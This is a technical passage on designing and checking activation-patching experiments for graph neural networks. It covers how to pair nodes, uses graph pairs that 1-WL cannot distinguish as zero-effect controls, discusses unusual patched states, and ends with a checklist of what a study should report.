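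The experimenter should average the effects, not the donor states. Across the 120 pairings, the average donor state for node 4 is 1.2, which is not the state of any node in either graph. Patching in this value changes the output by only 1.44, whereas the average effect across the pairings is 3.6.

Methods that align graphs for other purposes often use such blends. *Graph Mixup with Soft Alignments* (Ling, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) creates additional training data by mixing pairs of graphs, after matching each node of one graph to a weighted combination of nodes in the other. The alignment matters for training. On a dataset where the class depends on a small pattern such as a cycle, mixing graphs in a random node order reduced a GIN's accuracy from 91.47% to 52.88%. For patching, though, a weighted match generally turns the donor into a graph with fractional edges. A full swap would then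 no longer have to reproduce the donor's output, so the experimenter could not use it as a check.

### Units that need no node pairing

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers patch anything from whole layers to attention heads and single neurons. On graphs, some of these choices avoid the pairing problem under certain conditions.

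**Pooled states.** A readout may compute several totals over the nodes before a final step combines them. If the toy readout keeps both the sum of the states and the sum of their squares, the totals are 9 and 19 for the ring and 9 and 27 for the triangles. Patching the first total has no effect, and patching the second can transfer the entire difference. This method doesn't require matching nodes between the graphs, but it shows only which total the output uses, not which layer produced the difference.

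Replacing all states after the last message-passing layer gives 27 under every pairing of nodes, because the readout ignores order. Replacing them at an earlier layer does the same only if the later layers also use the donor's edges. Otherwise the result depends on which node in the receiving graph gets each donor state.

Patching **one neuron at all nodes** needs no pairing if the readout adds up each neuron separately, but it does if the readout combines neurons within a node first. Suppose every node keeps its state from layer 1 as a second neuron, and the readout multiplies the two neurons at each node before adding. The outputs are 7 for the ring and 9 for the triangles. Patching the layer-2 neuron at all nodes then gives 6 under the number pairing and 9 under the neighbour pairing, so the sign of the effect depends on the pairing.

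If a network marks each node in turn, using a separate copy of the graph each time, the experimenter can replace the pooled result of one copy without pairing its nodes with those of the other graph. Over all six copies, the squares add up to 114 for the ring and 162 for the triangles. Replacing the result of any one ring copy with one from the triangles raises the ring's total by 8, because all copies of the same graph are equivalent.

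If the nodes have several colours, the experimenter only has to match copies by the colour of the marked node. Decalin and bicyclopentyl separate after three layers with one mark, and the squares in each copy then add up as follows:

| Marked node | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl | Effect of replacing one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 306 | 314 | +8 |
| Near | 167 | 177 | +10 |
| Far | 144 | 154 | +10 |

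Each number is the count of ways to leave the marked node and return in six steps, where a step may stay in place. A walk around a five-carbon ring takes five steps, so one of the six stays in place. That step can come at any of six points, and the walk can go in either direction, which gives 12 walks from every node of bicyclopentyl. A walk around a six-carbon ring uses all six steps, so there are only 2. In decalin, the junctions lie on two rings and the other nodes on one, so the junctions' copies gain 12 − 4 = 8 and the other nodes' copies gain 12 − 2 = 10.

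### Networks that store states for node pairs

In a network such as PPGN, the states contain the edges. If the experimenter replaces all the states under any one-to-one pairing of the nodes, the rest of the run is the donor run with different node numbers, so the output is always the donor's. Replacing all the states is another useful check on the code, but it gives the same result at every layer and so cannot locate the difference.

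The result of a smaller patch can depend on how the experimenter matches the two graphs. Suppose a layer keeps the adjacency matrix $A$ alongside the product $A^2$, and the readout multiplies the two entries for each ordered pair of nodes and adds the results. This counts closed three-step walks, so the output is 0 for the six-node ring and 12 for the two triangles. Before the product, the states of the 36 ordered pairs are identical across the graphs if the experimenter matches pairs by type (a node with itself, adjacent or non-adjacent). Matching nodes by number instead matches some adjacent pairs with non-adjacent ones.

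| Replaced in the ring's run | Output, pair states matched by type | Output, nodes paired by number |
|---|---|---|
| The copy of $A$ | 0 | 4 |
| The product $A^2$ | 12 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

Matching by type attributes the whole difference to the matrix product, where the graphs separate. Matching by number attributes a third of the difference to the copied input, even though that input has the same multiset of entries in both graphs.

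Matching by type ignores which pairs share a node, as (1, 2) and (2, 3) do. This matters in deeper networks, where the next matrix product would combine the states of such pairs. Once the graphs have separated, the result can therefore depend on which states of the same type the experimenter exchanges, so averaging over several matchings is again necessary.

Experiments on protein models confirm that where a computation appears to happen depends on whether pair states are patched. Lu and colleagues studied three models that store a state for each amino acid in the chain and another for each pair. They tried to transfer a hairpin, in which the chain folds back alongside itself, into a protein with a helix at the same place, or the reverse. Replacing both kinds of state in all 48 blocks of the main network worked in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. In these successful cases, patching the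 amino-acid states in a single block worked best in the first few blocks, while patching pair states became effective around block 25 and, in two of the models, peaked near block 35.

That later window applies when both members of each patched pair lie inside the transferred region. When the patches also included pairs with only one member inside the region, they stayed effective into the last blocks. Lu and colleagues explain that the smaller patch needs several more blocks to make the surrounding chain consistent with the new region. On graphs, an experimenter who patches the pair states of a few nodes must also choose between these two sets of pairs, and should report results for both.

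Patching only the single-node states can miss the difference altogether. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) found that in one of these protein models, a linear probe can recover the distance between two amino acids from the pair states in deep blocks, but hardly at all from any single amino acid's state.

### Keeping the inputs aligned

Proteins have an order along the chain, as text does, so Lu and colleagues could align regions of 15 to 20 amino acids by position. For text, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full alignment, where all prompts come from one template, from partial alignment, where they share only a few key roles. For prompts of different lengths, it introduces schemas, which divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject, and the method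 adds up the scores of all tokens in a span.

The groups of nodes with equal states before separation can serve as a schema for graphs. In the marked example, the total effects after layer 2 are 0 for the marked node, +10 for its two neighbours and −2 for the other three nodes. These totals are the same however nodes are paired within the groups, if the patch comes after the last message-passing layer and the readout adds up separate contributions from the nodes. Reporting the result by group is also more useful than reporting it by node number.

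He et al. avoid the pairing problem by leaving the graph unchanged, but their signed scores can still cancel across nodes. Haklay et al. measured the effect of such pooling in the language model GPT-2 small, where they ranked connections by their importance for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between rankings that let positive and negative scores at different positions cancel and rankings that did not. Rankings made by one method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Adding up scores can also favour connections with weak effects at many positions over those with a strong effect at one.

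Cancellation is a particular problem when the two runs use different graphs, because it can hide a bad pairing. Under the number pairing, the false effects of +9 and −9 at layer 1 average to zero over the nodes. The neighbour pairing gives the same average, but there every effect is zero. Reporting the average absolute effect alongside the signed one reveals the problem, since it is 3 under the number pairing and 0 under the neighbour pairing.

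## Judging a study that uses such a control

A theorem guarantees the zero effect for any weights, so researchers who observe it learn nothing new about the network or any circuit they claim to have found in it. Passing the control is evidence only that the patching code and the node pairing work.

Correct code can still lead to a wrong conclusion, for example when a patch effect depends on the node pairing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a different problem in language models, where backup components take over part of a task when patching disrupts the component that normally does it. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so patching revealed only the remaining 30%. The control cannot detect this because its patches disrupt nothing.

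### Claims about algorithms

To test a claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, a researcher uses an alignment map, a function that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. The researcher exchanges one variable between two runs and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be made to fit any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights agreed perfectly with an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

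An indistinguishable pair cannot reveal that a map from states to variables is meaningless. Paired nodes have equal states, so even a meaningless map gives them equal variables, and swapping those variables changes nothing.

The pair can, however, refute some claims, such as the claim that a message-passing network computes whether each atom lies in a six-membered ring. Every carbon atom in decalin lies in such a ring and none in bicyclopentyl does, but atoms of the same colour have equal states in both molecules. No map can turn equal states into different answers, so the network does not compute this property. The proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that different inputs produce different internal states. The network may still use a feature that usually occurs with six-membered rings in its training data.

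### Patches that create unusual states

In a correctly run control, every patch replaces a state with an equal one, so the network never processes a state that it would not have produced anyway. Ordinary patching experiments do create states that the network would not otherwise produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that exchanging the values of individual neurons between runs will eventually create them for almost any set of normal states. Suppose the normal values of two neurons fill a circle of radius $r$. If the experimenter takes the first neuron's value from the circle's rightmost point and the second's from its top, the combined state lies $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the circle. An unusual state is harmless if what is unusual about it does not affect the later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that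 normal inputs never activate.

Patches between nodes of different colours in the same graph can test this. In the six-node ring with a leaf attached to each node, the toy network gives inner nodes state 4 and leaves state 2 after one layer. If the experimenter copies a leaf's state into an inner node, the next layer gives that node state 12, whereas every node in an unpatched run has state 14 or 6 at that layer.

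The theorem doesn't determine the size of this effect. But if only one message-passing layer follows the patch, the effect must be the same in the two triangles with leaves, because the patched node has neighbours of the same colours in both graphs and each neighbour receives the same changed message. If two layers follow the patch, the patched node acts like a marked node, and the effects can differ. The table shows the results for a readout that sums the squares of the states.

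| Layers after the patch | Output of both graphs without a patch | Effect in the ring with leaves | Effect in the triangles with leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,392 | −176 | −176 |
| 2 | 16,224 | −2,112 | −2,080 |

The equality in the first row holds for any weights, so it provides a second check with a known answer. Unlike the first, this check involves unusual states and a nonzero effect. It follows from the theorem but is not a published method, and it requires a graph pair with at least two colours.

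These patches also provide a baseline for the main experiment. The donor and receiving runs use the same graph, so the effect cannot come from a difference in structure. If patching between two graphs that the network separates has no larger effect than this, misplaced states could explain its effect.

The experimenter can also measure how unusual a patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of language models, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

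$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the patched state, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of unpatched states. The library flags a patched state if $D$ is above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as potentially misleading if its effect is at least 10% of the difference between the two unpatched outputs.

Both thresholds need changing for graph pairs. The 10% threshold should be a percentage of the positive control's output difference. The threshold of 2 suits a single neuron, but for 64 normally distributed neurons the typical distance is about 8, so nearly every normal state would exceed it. A better threshold is the distance that only 5% of unpatched states from other graphs exceed. The mean and covariance should come from training graphs, because a small symmetric graph has too few distinct states to estimate them.

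### How often 1-WL fails on real data

Most known pairs are small and symmetric and have no node features, unlike the graphs on which researchers train networks. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, examined 11 common datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. Three rounds of 1-WL separated every pair of non-isomorphic graphs in ten of them.

The exception was MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports counts that match Zopf's percentages exactly. Of the 164 molecules without an isomorphic duplicate, 1-WL tells 53 apart from all others after one round, 152 after two and 158 after three. More rounds might separate some of the remaining six, so an experimenter who wants to use them should run the test until it stops.

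Larger collections of molecules may contain no failures. Naik and Krishnan (2026), in *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output*, found that 1-WL separates all 232,191 molecules they took from MOSES, a large molecular dataset. They had to construct their six examples of failure, which have at most seven atoms each. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) slightly overstates this by saying that 1-WL separates all graphs in widely used datasets, given the result for MUTAG. Chemistry provides a few other examples of failure, such as decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* mentions. Both consist of 20 carbon atoms, each bonded to three others, and 20 hydrogen atoms.

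When 1-WL fails to distinguish graphs, the failure rarely limits accuracy. Zopf calculated the highest accuracy a classifier could reach if it had to give graphs with equal colour counts the same label. After three rounds this was 100% for MUTAG, because the molecules that 1-WL does not distinguish have the same label. For IMDB-BINARY, a set of social networks, it was 88.60%, but Subramonian and colleagues obtained the same figure for a classifier that separates all non-isomorphic graphs. That limit comes from isomorphic graphs with different labels, so a more expressive network would not raise it.

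Indistinguishable pairs are therefore not representative of typical inputs. This matters less when testing the code, because a wrong layer number or node pairing is a fault on any graph. But some faults may appear only with large graphs or many features, and tests on the usual pairs would miss them.

Networks with few layers allow a more realistic control. If two graphs have equal colour counts after $L$ rounds of 1-WL, an ordinary network with $L$ layers cannot distinguish them, even if later rounds would. If the experimenter pairs nodes that have the same colour after round $L$, every state patch has zero effect. Such graph pairs are much more common in real data than pairs that 1-WL never distinguishes. In MUTAG, 111 of the 164 molecules share their colour counts with a different molecule after one round, and 12 still do after two. In NCI1, another molecule dataset, about 20 of roughly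 4,000 do after two rounds. For graph convolutional networks, the colour counts must match after one more round because of how these networks scale messages.

For deeper networks, the experimenter can add a real molecule to both graphs of a known pair as a separate component. For example, one graph can contain the molecule and the six-node ring, while the other contains the same molecule and the two triangles. No messages pass between the components, so the new graphs are still indistinguishable.

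### Nodes and links within one graph

Even if 1-WL separates all the graphs in a dataset, a network may still be unable to distinguish nodes or node pairs within one graph. *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies link prediction, where a network estimates whether two nodes should share an edge. In a six-node ring without features, all nodes have the same state, so a network that scores a possible link only from the states of its two ends gives neighbours and opposite nodes the same score. The paper introduces a measure of how common such cases are in a dataset.

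*The Isomorphism Trap*, a preprint posted in July 2026 that has not gone through peer review, questions whether isomorphism tests are relevant to node classification at all. *The Isomorphism Trap* (2026) makes three arguments:

- When nodes have varied features, the test's colours mix features with structure.
- Nodes with equivalent positions in the graph may need different labels, and nodes with different positions may need the same one.
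- Message passing spreads information through the graph, and tasks that depend on structure require sensitivity to it, not the ability to tell non-isomorphic nodes apart.

Subramonian and colleagues found that, in the datasets they examined, grouping graphs or nodes by 1-WL colours gave almost no information about their labels.

These arguments concern 1-WL as a measure of how useful a network is. The control uses 1-WL only to determine which states must be equal, and that use remains valid if the starting colours include the features. If two nodes have the same colour but different labels, a message-passing network must get at least one of them wrong, but patching between them still has zero effect.

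Varied features create a practical problem because they can leave almost no nodes with the same colour. In PubMed, a citation network, all 19,717 nodes have different colours. In Cora, another citation network, 2,683 of the 2,708 nodes have a unique colour, and each of the other 25 shares its colour with at least one other node.

A graph in which every node has its own colour cannot belong to an indistinguishable pair. Each colour identifies one node and records the colours of its neighbours, so the colours determine every edge. A study of node classification on such data therefore needs separate control graphs, in which several nodes share the same features.

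### Graphs that a trained network treats as the same

A network that can separate two graphs may not use the difference between them to compute its output. When Subramonian and colleagues trained GINs, the similarity of two graphs' internal representations was usually a better predictor of whether the graphs had the same label than the similarity of their 1-WL colours was. Training had apparently made the networks ignore some of the differences that 1-WL detects.

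Researchers can look directly for inputs that a trained network fails to tell apart. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, adapted a method from research on vision and hearing. A metamer is an input that looks different from a reference input but produces nearly the same internal states. To create one, they start with random values and adjust them step by step to reduce the difference between the two sets of states at a chosen layer:

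$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ comes from the reference graph and $h'$ from the new one. The main experiments kept the edges fixed, changed the node features and matched the states after the first layer. They covered six kinds of graph neural network and five node-classification datasets: the citation networks Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, and the web-page networks Squirrel and Chameleon. The table gives the cosine similarity between the old and new features (100% means the same direction) and the share of nodes whose predicted class stayed the same.

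| Network | Feature similarity, Cora | Same prediction, Cora | Feature similarity, PubMed | Same prediction, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 99.9% |
| ChebNet | 14.8% | 96.0% | 24.3% | 99.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 12.6% | 95.9% | 21.2% | 99.9% |
| GIN | 10.4% | 97.1% | 19.3% | 99.8% |
| GAT | 15.0% | 95.0% | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| Graphormer | 14.8% | 94.6% | 42.7% | 99.8% |

On Squirrel and Chameleon, 82% to 92% of predictions stayed the same. In four-layer networks, matching a deeper layer generally produced metamers whose features and predictions were even less consistent with each other.

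Xu, Jiang and colleagues also tried changing the edges, for GCN and ChebNet. The new graphs were almost identical to the originals by a similarity measure based on 1-WL colours, but only about 80% of predictions stayed the same. They conclude that structural metamers do not exist for these models. That is not true in general, because if all nodes have the same features, the six-node ring and the two triangles produce identical states in both kinds of network, whatever the weights.

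The conclusion is more plausible for the datasets in the study. All nodes in PubMed have different colours, so 1-WL distinguishes it from every non-isomorphic graph. The similarity measure didn't detect this because it started from the nodes' neighbour counts and ignored their features. But a different graph could still produce nearly the same states because of the trained weights, and failing to find one doesn't rule this out.

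Unlike 1-WL pairs, which differ in ways a network's architecture cannot detect, metamers mainly reveal differences the network has learned to ignore. But the architecture can also cause some of the invariance that metamers reveal. For example, if each node has 1,000 features and the first layer has 64 units, at least 936 independent directions of change in a node's combined input have almost no effect on that layer, even before training. Comparing metamers for trained and untrained networks would show how much of the invariance is learned.

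Metamers with fixed edges are convenient for patching because each node in one graph corresponds to the same node in the other. But they are not exact negative controls, because their states match only approximately and only from the chosen layer onwards. Patching some of the nodes before that layer can have a large effect.

### What a study should report

A zero effect is hard to interpret unless the study reports what the control could have detected. The examples in this checklist describe an imaginary study of a six-layer message-passing network.

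| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and test level | The two graphs, the strongest test that fails on them and how the experimenter confirmed that they differ | Decalin and bicyclopentyl; 1-WL fails; closed five-step walks differ (0 and 20) |
| Features | All node and edge features, and whether the test used them as starting colours | Number of attached hydrogen atoms, included in the test |
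| Node pairing | The rule for choosing partners and the sizes of the colour classes | Same final colour; classes of 2, 4 and 4 nodes |
| Precision | Number format, evaluation mode and batch size | Double precision, evaluation mode, one graph per batch |
| Noise floor | Largest effect on the pair and on isomorphic copies | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ on the pair; up to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in 19 sets of copies |
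| Positive control | A pair that the network separates, with effects in both directions | Decalin and a ten-carbon chain; replacing all states and edges gives the donor's output |
| Number of sites | Every node, layer and group of neurons patched, and any correction for multiple tests | 60 single-node sites, compared by their largest effect |
| Weights | Trained or random, and how many sets | The trained network and five random initialisations |
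| Unusual states | Effects of patches between different colours, and how far the patched states lie from normal ones | Equal effects in both molecules when one layer follows the patch |
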